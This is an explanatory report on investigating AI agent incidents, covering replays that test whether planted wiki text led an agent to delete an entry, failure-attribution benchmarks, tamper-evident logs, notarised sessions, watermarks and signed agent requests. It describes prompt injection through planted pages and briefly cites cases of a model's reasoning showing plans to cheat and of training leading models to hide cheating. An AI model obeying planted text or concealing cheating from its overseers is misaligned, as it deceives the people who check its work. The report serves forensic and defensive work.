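- The investigator decided beforehand what would count as an attempt to delete the entry, and applied the same rule to both groups.
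- The runs are independent, and there are enough of them. One deletion in 200 is a rough estimate. Taking the less favourable end of the 95% confidence interval for each rate lowers the 97% to about 80%.

If an investigator tests many passages and reports only the one with the most dramatic result, that result will sometimes be due to luck. Testing the passage again in a fresh set of runs can show whether it was.

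The replay's starting point also matters. If the agent read the planted text on Monday and saved a note about it, removing the page from Tuesday's run would leave the note in place. The agent might then delete the entry just as often, and the page would seem to have had no effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the general point that measuring an event's total effect requires starting the replay before the event.

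If the agent deleted the entry in 38 of 200 runs in both groups, the lower limit would be zero. The suspect text would have made no difference to the overall rate, and the investigator should look at the system prompt, the operator's messages and the model itself. Equal rates don't prove that the text was irrelevant on the night, since it could have caused some deletions and prevented as many others. But that would be an odd coincidence, so model error or directed use would become much more likely than compromise through that page.

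If the agent rarely or never deletes the entry in the replay, with or without the text, the replay has probably left out something that mattered, such as a saved note or the original model version. This result therefore does not rule out the agent as the cause.

A high probability of necessity still doesn't prove compromise, because the text may be an innocent note between human editors. The wiki's edit history may be more useful than the agent's log for establishing who wrote it.

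More than one factor can be necessary for the same harm. If the agent deletes the entry only when the planted text is present and a filter is switched off, changing either condition prevents the harm, and each can have a probability of necessity near 100%. Shah's tool can divide responsibility between such factors by averaging each one's effect over different combinations of the others. In an artificial case in which two steps both had to go wrong, it gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45. These shares help in deciding what to repair, but an incident is still a compromise even if the attacker is responsible for only half of it.

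### Finding the step or passage automatically

Replaying every step and every passage of a long run would take a lot of computation, so researchers have tried using language models to identify the likely cause from the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the earliest mistake in each run whose correction would have made the run succeed. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

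Zhang and colleagues had language models read each log whole, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrow it down by half. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the exact step was right 14.2%. Step accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. On the short logs, a model that read the whole log at once did worse than random guessing.

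Later methods are much more accurate. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps through the map in both directions. Using the model GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When failures and came within three steps in 71.7%. The three original methods scored between 17.9% and 31.5% on the exact step with the same model, so most of the gain over them came from the method rather than a newer model.

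Deng and colleagues also report 80.3% on 300 text runs from a newer test, Who&When Pro, but GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% there just by reading the whole log. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the test's makers created its 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. This makes the correct answer more certain than expert opinion would, but the insertion can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the eight text systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the inserted error. A model could find the error by noticing this gap, which might not appear in a real incident.

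Methods that start by shortlisting possible causes can exclude the true one early. Human experts marked a step in each of 869 runs, and the shortlist in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) included that step in only 42% of them.

These tests concern failed tasks, and finding the step at which an agent went wrong does not show whether an attacker caused the error. Other methods look for the text responsible for an output. *TracLLM* (2025) estimates which passages in a long input led to the output. Its evaluation inserted malicious passages into the input, so the correct answer was known. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. Outsiders rarely have these weights for a commercial model, so the provider would have to do the tracing or give an investigator access. *PIShield* (2025) points out that someone must first detect that malicious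 text influenced the output. A tool that always returns the most influential passage will return one even when the cause was an ordinary model error.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to treating such a finding as a cause when it rests only on reading the log, because a reader cannot separate what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. Their own count of how attacks reached agents shows the problem. In one collection, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the test tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the count does not show that this route is especially vulnerable. Automated methods are best used to choose which steps and passages to replay.

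### What the model's written reasoning adds

The model's reasoning trace can shorten the search considerably. If the hotel agent wrote "the page asks me to remove outdated listings, so I will delete the guesthouse", the investigator would know which sentence to test. The trace might instead show that the agent falsely assumed the guesthouse had closed. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat.

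But a trace does not always reflect what caused the action, and training can make it less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that penalising a model during training for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. An investigator should therefore ask the provider whether it trained the model on the content of its traces.

A trace that mentions the planted text is stronger evidence about the cause than one that doesn't. Suppose 60% of traces mention the planted text when it misled the model, and 2% contain something similar when the model made an ordinary mistake. A mention then favours compromise by 30 to 1, while the absence of one favours model error by only about 2.5 to 1.

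Asking the agent afterwards why it deleted the entry provides even weaker evidence. The model would write a new explanation from whatever text was in its context, and that explanation could be plausible without being a record of the original decision.

Investigators can use replay to partly check whether the reasoning in the trace led to the deletion. They can remove the sentence about outdated listings, let the model continue from that point, and count the deletions again. If the rate stays the same, that sentence probably didn't lead to the deletion, even if it seems to explain it.

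## Making a log show when it has been altered

A replay can mislead if someone has edited the recorded inputs it starts from. A clean log of the operator's messages in the MJ Rathbun case would be much stronger evidence if the operator could not have altered it unnoticed. Tamper-evident logs make such edits detectable but cannot prevent them.

### Chaining the entries together

The simplest method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write it as:

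Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash formula, ‖ means "joined to", and Cᵢ is the hash that the logging program stores beside the entry.

Suppose the hotel manager orders the agent to delete the guesthouse's entry, and later changes that order in the log to "Check the spelling". The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Log entry | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 2 |
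|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager: "Update our entry" | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. Manager: "Delete the guesthouse's" | 40b9 | b816 |
| 3. Agent opens the wiki page | e25a | 1f4d |
| 4. Agent saves the wiki page | 9d03 | 60aa |

If the manager changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who recomputes its hash gets b816 but finds 40b9 in the log. Replacing 40b9 with b816 moves the mismatch to entry 3, whose hash depended on the old value. To remove every mismatch, the manager has to replace every hash from entry 2 onwards, which changes the last one from 9d03 to 60aa. Anyone who wrote down 9d03 before the change will know that the log has been altered.

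### Checking one entry among a million

A hash chain is slow to check when the log is long. To confirm that an old entry belongs to a log with a known final hash, an investigator has to work through every later entry. Crosby and Wallach calculated that this would take about 800 MB of hashes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, while their own design needed about 3 KB.

It builds on the Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. If the hashes of the hotel's four entries are a, b, c and d, the program computes g = H(a ‖ b) and h = H(c ‖ d), and the root is k = H(g ‖ h).

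An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 2, the proof consists of a and h. The investigator hashes the entry to get b, combines it with a to get g, combines that with h, and checks that the result is k. The hotel does not have to disclose its other entries, which might contain guests' names.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels can hold 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, so an investigator can check one entry among a million with 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

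A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. If k is the combined hash of the first four entries and l is the combined hash of the three new ones, the new root is H(k ‖ l). Someone who kept k needs only l to check the new root. If the hotel had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the first four entries would no longer produce k, and the hotel could not find a value of l for which H(k ‖ l) equalled the new root. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

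Crosby and Wallach also found a way to check that search results are complete. Suppose the logging program flags every entry that records a deletion, along with each pair of hashes above it. An investigator who asks for all the deletions can then verify that the hotel has not withheld a flagged entry. This works only if the program set the flags correctly when it wrote the entries.

### Why the owner can still rewrite everything

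A manager who controls the log can recompute all the hashes in well under a second and hand over a new log that passes every check above. A digital signature does not help if the manager also has the signing key. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested whether such replacements could be detected in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a design for logging agents' actions. They built ten alternative versions of a log, each with a complete and valid set of hashes. Checks of the log alone detected none of them, while comparison with previously published roots detected all ten.

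So an earlier root, or the last hash of a chain, has to be stored where the owner cannot change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits.

One option is a trusted timestamp. Under RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the log's owner sends a hash of the log to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority never receives the log itself. If the hotel has a token for this version of the log from 3 a.m. and the guesthouse owner complained at 9, the manager did not write this version in response to the complaint.

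But the authority does not examine what it stamps, and the token does not identify who requested it. A manager who expected trouble could have obtained tokens at 3 a.m. for both the true log and an altered one, then shown the investigator only the altered one.

This is harder when an outside party, called a witness, keeps the latest root of the log and accepts a new one only with a consistency proof. Once the witness has the root of the true log, the manager cannot replace it with the root of the cleaned-up version. Crosby and Wallach call such parties auditors, and their design needs at least one honest auditor. They stress that someone has to do the checking, because an owner who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can safely tamper with the entries it covers.

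Public transparency logs apply the same idea on a large scale. A browser confirms a website's identity by checking a certificate issued by one of many certification authorities. An authority could issue a certificate for a bank's website to an impostor without the bank knowing. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, so the bank can watch for any it did not request. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed receipt. If the log later fails to produce an inclusion proof for that certificate, the receipt is evidence against the log's operator.

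According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates. Laurie and colleagues point out that the mechanism could work for any kind of data. An AI operator could publish only the roots of its activity logs and keep the conversations private, but someone would have to decide which operators must publish the roots.

These methods protect only what the owner logged before sending out the root. They work best when the owner did not yet know there would be a dispute, so they are less useful against a manager who ordered the deletion and knew from the start.

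### Keys that the logging machine destroys

The person who alters a log may also be an intruder. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a computer that is normally honest but that an attacker might take over. Their solution uses what cryptographers now call forward-secure keys:

1. The logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀.
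2. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code, which nobody without the key can produce.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and destroys the old key.
4. The trusted computer, which still has A₀, can recompute every key and check every code.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. The attacker cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, and so cannot forge codes for earlier entries. If the attacker deletes those entries, the trusted computer will find the gap when it next receives the log.

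The Binance attackers removed traces of their initial compromise. A log of this kind on the affected machines could have exposed the deletion but not restored the missing entries. Schneier and Kelsey say that preventing deletion requires storage that nobody can erase, such as paper printouts.

Forward-secure keys offer little protection against the machine's owner, who can save A₀ at the start. Kelsey cautioned in a 2006 mailing-list message that logs protected this way "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*). Such logs are therefore more useful for investigating a compromise than for checking an operator who denies having ordered something.

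Schneier and Kelsey also suggested that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If the hotel's computer and the wiki's server did this, the hotel could not rewrite its log without contradicting the wiki's.

### How an intact log can mislead

A log can pass every check and still give a false picture of what happened. The hotel manager could cause this in four ways.

The manager could make a false entry. If the hotel's software writes "Check the spelling" when the manager orders the deletion, the chain will preserve the false entry. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software falsify its own record as it ran, and the software's hash chain verified on all 28 records. A second record kept by someone else partly solves this problem. Here, the provider's copy of the conversation would contain the real order, unless the hotel ran the model itself.

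The manager could also omit an event from the log. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signatures and hash chains cannot rule this out. If an agent made two authorised edits and an unauthorised one that nobody logged, the log would be identical to that of an agent that made only the two authorised edits, so no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart. A log with no deletions therefore cannot establish that the agent never deleted anything, although a single authenticated entry recording a deletion can refute that claim.

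Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented case in which a company's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. Comparing the two records reveals the extra email, but explaining it takes more evidence, such as the gateway's record of which program connected.

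A log can be missing entries even if nobody has tampered with it. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, saved incomplete records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. The program rejected some of the model's replies, such as those that called several tools at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Numbering the entries would not have exposed these omissions, because a gap in the numbers appears only if the program assigned a number to the missing event.

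Truncation means cutting off the end of a log. If the manager removes everything after entry 1, the remaining log is still a valid chain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed those at the last entry, because no later hash depended on it. Schneier and Kelsey add a closing entry, so that a log without one looks unfinished. A witness can also keep the number of entries along with the root. If it has a root for 400 entries and the hotel hands over 350, 50 are missing. The manager could still remove, undetected, any entries written after the witness received its last root.

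Finally, the manager could give one log to the guesthouse owner's lawyer and a different one to the hotel's insurer. Both logs would pass verification, so neither recipient would notice anything wrong. This is called a split view, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator of a Certificate Transparency log could create one too. Their standard therefore treats each log as a trusted third party.

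Recipients can detect a split view by comparing roots, or the owner can publish each root in one place that everyone reads. Two different signed roots for the same log at the same length are good evidence against the owner, or whoever else had the signing key. But the lawyer and the insurer won't compare roots if they don't know about each other.

### Designs for AI agents and what they cost

Speed is not much of an obstacle to tamper-evident logging. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could log 1,750 events per second on one processor core, including the signatures. *Agent Flight Recorder* combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and publishes the roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The abstract describes the 48 microseconds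 as added time, but the results show an addition of about 28. Either figure is trivial next to a model call that takes seconds. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the program had to sign a new root.

Publishing costs more, and the operator has to choose how often to do it. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost for 100,000 events at one event per second:

| Events per published root | Time before a root protects an entry | Cost on a low-fee network | Cost on the main Ethereum network |
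|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | Up to 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | Up to about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

These figures come from transactions on a test network and assumed fees, so real costs would vary. Most of the events were simulated, but the delay was also small in five real coding runs.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only where the parties have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. The hotel and the guesthouse are in roughly that position. Companies that already share an auditor may find a timestamping authority or a transparency log cheaper and simpler. A blockchain stores only the roots, so the hotel would still have to keep the entries and hand them over.

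Other designs deal with privacy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what agents are allowed to do, erases the contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies. An investigator could then use a hash to authenticate a copy someone else had kept, but could not recover the erased text from the hash. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes small evidence records of predictable size for settings such as clinical trials.

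*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents a system that seals a whole agent session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log. In tests, the system rejected all three kinds of tampering. It captured every expected model call but only about 65% of all the evidence the test scenarios were supposed to produce, so a tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes the system as experimental and warns that whoever holds the key can sign a false record.

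### Draft standards and actual use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has received several proposals for agent logs. They differ mainly in how much they rely on the operator.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies chained records with optional signatures. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packages a signed chain with a program that verifies it. In both cases, an operator who holds the keys could rebuild the log before handing it over. An investigator should not rely on the program bundled with *AIVS* either, since the party under investigation could have changed it to report success.

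*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the operator sign each record but gives the log to an independent custodian, who checks the sequence for gaps. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) has the platform that issued an agent's identity sign the entries, so that the agent cannot forge them. These entries cover events such as an agent's creation and revocation, so they would not show who ordered a wiki edit. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines receipts from a transparency log with evidence about the software that produced each record.

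These proposals come from individuals. Another draft, AIMS, comes from an IETF working group and, according to Zhao, requires tamper-evident audit records. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log could meet that minimum and still not show which text the hotel's agent deleted.

None of these drafts is a standard. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), another draft on agent records, carries a notice that drafts last at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress." The versions by Stone, Emirdag, Kuehlewind and Birkholz, and Hood had all expired by the end of November 2026, though newer ones may have replaced them.

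Certificate Transparency and trusted timestamps are established technology, but agent software rarely uses either. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the software itself, and the other thirteen lacked even that. A language model judged the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company also found none that met the test.

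Seyedkazemi Ardebili reviewed the documentation of 11 commercial and open-source tracing tools and likewise found none that offered tamper-evident storage. Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not sign or chain their records of individual model calls either. The closest feature in use was in Amazon's CloudTrail, which signs hashes of its logs of customers' requests to Amazon's services but does not cover the text a model received or produced. Dai and colleagues also cite Dapr, free software for running distributed applications, which added tamper detection for workflow histories in June 2026 but leaves it off by default.

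Someone investigating an incident today should therefore expect an ordinary log that its owner could have edited. It is still worth asking the owner to get a trusted timestamp for the log as soon as the complaint arrives, because investigators could then detect any later change.

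## Proving that an output came from a given model or agent

Many incident reports start with only a picture of a chatbot's output and no log. In 2024, a Reddit user shared an exchange in which a student used Google's chatbot Gemini for a school assignment about elder abuse. After a long session, Gemini called the student a burden on society and wrote "Please die." Futurism reported online speculation that the student might have given Gemini a custom persona designed to misbehave, or might have slipped in a message that triggered the response and then hidden it.

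A screenshot cannot prove that a given model produced a reply, or even that the reply existed. Any major browser lets a user edit a page's text before taking the screenshot. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic* reported that a "Banned and reported to authorities" message attributed to Claude, which went viral on X, was not real.

A real reply can also mislead because of how someone chose it. Suppose a chatbot writes something vile once in 5,000 attempts on average. Someone who asks 5,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one such reply, and someone who asks 20,000 times has a 98% chance. Even if nobody tries to deceive, a million ordinary conversations at the same rate would produce about 200 vile replies, and people would share those and not the rest.

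| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Almost nothing | Editing, hidden instructions, selection |
| Exported transcript | Almost nothing, unless the provider confirms it | Editing, deleted messages, selection |
| Share link on the provider's site | A page edited in the user's browser | Hidden settings, omitted messages, selection |
| Reply signed by the provider | Editing after the signature | Anything the signature doesn't cover, selection |
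| Encrypted session with a live witness | Forgery by the user, if the witness is honest | Undisclosed parts, which model answered, selection |

### Share links and exports

The AI Incident Database lists a link to the Gemini conversation on Google's site, which is much better evidence than a screenshot because the student could not edit Google's page. It is harder to rule out that messages missing from the link prompted the reply, because Google lets users share a single prompt and response instead of the whole chat.

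ChatGPT's shared links have similar gaps. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account contains a snapshot of the conversation. The snapshot can be limited to one response, and its owner can later update or delete it. An investigator should check that the link's address belongs to the provider and save a dated copy at once, preferably in a web archive that neither side controls.

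The snapshot also omits custom instructions, which a user can apply to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* confirms that people who open a link cannot see them, but that the user's data export includes them. Investigators can therefore look for the instructions in the export and check part of the export against the link. The export may still not show the instructions used in the conversation, because the user can edit the file and may have changed the instructions since.

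Google's response was probably the best evidence in the Gemini case. The company said the reply violated its policies and, as Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* reported, appeared to be "an isolated incident". Google could check its own records, and if those records had shown a trick, it would have had good reason to blame the student. Its statement therefore makes a faked reply very unlikely and a hidden persona fairly unlikely.

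### Replies signed by both sides

If a provider signed each reply, outsiders would not have to depend on such a statement. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that existing chat services offer no reliable way to verify what a model wrote, in what context and when. Courts already rely on these conversations. In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, for example, investigators cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent. To authenticate such records, courts have to depend on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody tampered with the provider's logs.

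Chat users regenerate replies, rewrite earlier questions and delete conversations, so a simple hash chain doesn't suit a chat. Xing and colleagues make each question and answer one entry in a chain, and a regenerated reply starts a new branch instead of replacing the old one. Merkle trees combine the branches into a root for each conversation, and the conversations into a root for the account. Both the user and the provider sign the account root. Deleting a conversation leaves a marker in the tree. In a test with 21 KB of text, the extra data increased storage by 0.9%.

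With both signatures, neither the user nor the provider can invent the other's words alone, though they could still do so together. The second signature adds nothing when one company is both provider and operator, as OpenAI was on DseWiki. A user can also share a signed excerpt without disclosing the rest of the account, so the recipient can verify the words but cannot tell how many replies the user discarded.

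### Why a recorded session needs a live witness

A user can't prove what a website sent just by recording the encrypted connection. TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, gives the browser and the website the same secret key, so the user could make up any reply and encrypt it exactly as the website would have. A recording the user made alone is therefore no more convincing than a screenshot, as TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains.

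The TLSNotary software adds a witness to the connection while it is open. In its main mode, the user's computer and the witness jointly perform the browser's side of the encryption, and neither can complete the session without the other. The witness never sees the readable text. It signs a commitment, which works much like a hash of the exchange. The user can later reveal all or part of the exchange but cannot alter what they reveal.

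A witness who acts for people outside the session is called a notary, and those people have to trust the notary. In *Collusion-Minimized TLS Attestation Protocol for Decentralized Applications*, Şen, Osmanoğlu and colleagues (2026) warn that the user and the verifier could collude. If the hotel's own IT contractor had notarised the hotel's session, the guesthouse owner would have little reason to believe the result. Requiring separate statements from several independent notaries would help.

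Revealing only part of a session protects passwords, but it also lets a user hide the instruction that produced a shocking reply, so an investigator should ask for the whole request apart from credentials. API requests are usually better evidence than a chat website's traffic because they usually contain the full conversation. With a chat website, the earlier messages and custom instructions may exist only on the provider's servers.

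Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, measured the delay notarising adds. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds to answer a short request directly and about 2.5 seconds with a notary, rising to 6.6 seconds by the 32nd message because each request resends the growing conversation. The public notary they tested accepted only 4 KB of outgoing and 16 KB of incoming data per session.

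The tools are also unfinished. TLSNotary has released its first beta version but is not yet generally available. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, noted in April 2026 that tools of this kind supported only the older TLS 1.2 or a limited part of TLS 1.3. The larger obstacle for incident reports is that nobody can notarise a session after it has ended. A company can have its agent's sessions notarised from the start, but someone who receives an unexpected threat from a chatbot will not have set this up.

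### Checking which model wrote the text

A notarised session identifies the website that sent a reply, but even a genuine reply may be poor evidence about the model the customer chose, because the website may have used a different one. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would continue to downgrade some requests, partly because its terms forbid using its model to build competing AI systems.

The most direct check is to run the stated model again. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service designed so that the same model, hardware type, prompt, seed and settings always produce an identical output, so comparing the two outputs can settle a dispute. According to *LLM-42*, two popular programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted a method for making output repeatable. If the provider didn't use such a method, a rerun may differ by a few words even when the original output did come from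 the stated model.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a test that tolerates such differences:

1. The verifier feeds the prompt and the disputed output into a trusted copy of the model.
2. Using the provider's seed, the verifier works out which token the copy would have picked at each position.
3. Each disputed token gets a score of zero if it matches, and a higher score the further it fell behind the copy's choice.
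4. The verifier averages the scores and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly distinguished a full model from a version compressed to four bits per number. Smaller changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one model on mismatched hardware, the standard score could not reliably detect a slight change in temperature at a false alarm rate of 1%.

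These figures are more useful for auditing a provider than for settling a dispute about a single reply. A slightly altered model often picks the same tokens as the original, so a 60-word threat may be too short to show which of the two produced it. Text that a person made up would probably be much easier to detect, because most of its words would differ from the model's choices, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test this.

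The verifier also needs a trusted copy of the model and, unless the output was generated at temperature zero, the seed. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and check its temperature-zero outputs. For a model like Claude or Gemini, only the provider or someone it authorizes could run the test.

A provider can send a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with the text. The version by Karvonen and colleagues detected a compressed model from two tokens. But a dishonest provider could run any text through the model and produce a perfect fingerprint, so the fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text and doesn't prove that the model generated it. Statistical tests need only samples from the provider and a reference model, but they compare overall patterns, so they cannot authenticate a particular reply.

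A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a fairly small model. At that speed, proving a 100-token reply would take about three days.

### Hardware that vouches for software

Some processors have a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When a program starts there, the chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. An investigator can compare the signed hash with the hash of the published program. This process, called hardware attestation, identifies the model only if the signed hash also covers the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

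Grigor and colleagues estimate that running a model on protected hardware takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as usual, a much smaller slowdown than a mathematical proof would cause. A protected program can also relay requests to an outside provider and sign the replies, though it has access to the unencrypted text. In the team's tests, relaying added between almost nothing and about 20% to the time taken. Peer, a payments company, switched from notarised sessions to protected hardware and reported that its checks went from about thirty seconds to less than one. The TLSNotary project, which offers a competing method, objects that protected hardware moves the trust to the chip and its maker.

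The objection is fair, since researchers have extracted secrets from earlier chips of this kind. Attestation also cannot correct a false input. If the hotel's protected program received a forged copy of the wiki page, the chip would still correctly attest that the right program had read it.

### Watermarks and Content Credentials

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds while the model writes. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to pick from one half. Someone with the key can count how many tokens came from that half.

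About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text should be favoured ones. If each token is an independent coin toss, unmarked text would have 130 or more favoured tokens out of 200 less than once in 50,000 times. But it would have 13 or more out of 20, the same percentage, about 13% of the time. A short insult may therefore be impossible to identify even if the provider watermarked it. Rewriting the text also weakens the watermark.

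A watermark is more useful for showing that AI generated something than for showing that the AI acted badly. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* reported that an anonymous Reddit user posed as an engineer exposing fraud at a food delivery company and supported the story with AI-generated evidence. A watermark in such a document would be strong evidence of fabrication. A watermark in a supposed chatbot threat would show only that the model wrote the words, perhaps because a user asked it to repeat them.

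Content Credentials, a standard from the industry group C2PA, attach a signed record to a file. The record can name the program that created an image, list later edits and include a hash of the content, which no longer matches if someone changes the content without updating the record. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and many websites remove such data from uploads, so missing credentials are weak evidence about a file's origin. Valid credentials are only as reliable as the signer, and they seldom help with a chat reply that someone copied as plain text.

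### Signed requests from agents

An agent's disputed output is often an action on someone else's website. Anyone could have typed the names on the DseWiki edits. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that agents sign their requests instead. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address, so the website can fetch the public key and check the signature.

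The proposal is an IETF draft from September 2026, but companies already use the technique. Castle, which sells bot detection, shows how a website can verify requests that OpenAI's agent signs under chatgpt.com. *Verify an AI Agent* lists Anthropic and Cloudflare as other users.

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request. Signatures under chatgpt.com on the requests to DseWiki would have ruled out pranksters with ordinary scripts, but either OpenAI's own staff or an outside customer using OpenAI's agent could have produced them.

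The signature may not cover the action either. The minimum version covers the website's name but not the page, the type of request or the text being sent. Until the signature expires, anyone who captured the request could attach the signature to a different request to the same website. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The town wiki's administrators could attach the hotel agent's signature to a deletion it never requested. For a signed edit to be useful as evidence, the agent also has to sign a hash of the text. The wiki has to keep the signature and a dated copy of the public key, because the provider will eventually remove old keys.

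A missing signature proves very little. Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major warn that website operators can learn nothing about the sender from the lack of a signature.

### Identifiers and permissions

Signed requests identify whoever controls a key, but an investigator usually wants to know which agent acted and for whom. One proposal is to give each agent a visible identifier, though Grigor and colleagues point out that the version they reviewed was voluntary and had no protection against impersonation. Another is the delegated credential, a limited pass that a person gives an agent. For example, someone at a hotel might give an agent a pass to edit one wiki page until Friday. The pass can show that the hotel permitted an edit, which helps if the hotel later denies having an agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent or somebody at the hotel used it.

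Grigor and colleagues try to close this gap with an identity document that lists the agent's model, its tools and how to verify each one. They built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that submits a notarised reply from Claude Haiku 4.5 and attested market data with every trade, so an outsider can check that the model made the decision. The notarised version took 5.8 seconds per decision, and a version using protected hardware took 4.2 seconds.

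*Binding Agent ID* (2025) also adds proofs of an agent's calls to its provider. In the steps it describes, the agent records its own TLS session and holds the session keys. By TLSNotary's argument, the agent's operator could use those keys to invent the provider's reply unless an independent witness takes part.

### Three difficult cases

A stolen key or login defeats most of these methods, because they identify the credential used, not the person using it. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* describes malware that copied users' logged-in sessions. Notebookcheck explains that a thief with such a session needs neither the password nor the second login code. If the thief ordered a deletion, even a signed transcript would make it look as if the account's owner had ordered it, so an investigator would still need the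 login records.

Meunier and Major's draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The owner can remove the key from the published list, but each website may keep accepting the key until the site next fetches the list. An investigator should therefore compare the time of the disputed act with the time of the theft, not just the time of the removal.

When an operator runs an open-weight model at home, no provider can confirm that a reply came from the model, and the operator can usually turn off any watermark. A notary that attests to what the server sent would not help much, since the operator controls the server. The operator could publish a key and sign everything the agent does, but could also sign something typed by hand. An investigator could still rerun the model if the operator hands over the prompt, the seed and the settings. A match would show that the model can produce those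 words, though the operator could have searched through many prompts and seeds to get them. Attested hardware would give stronger evidence, but only if the operator had set it up beforehand.

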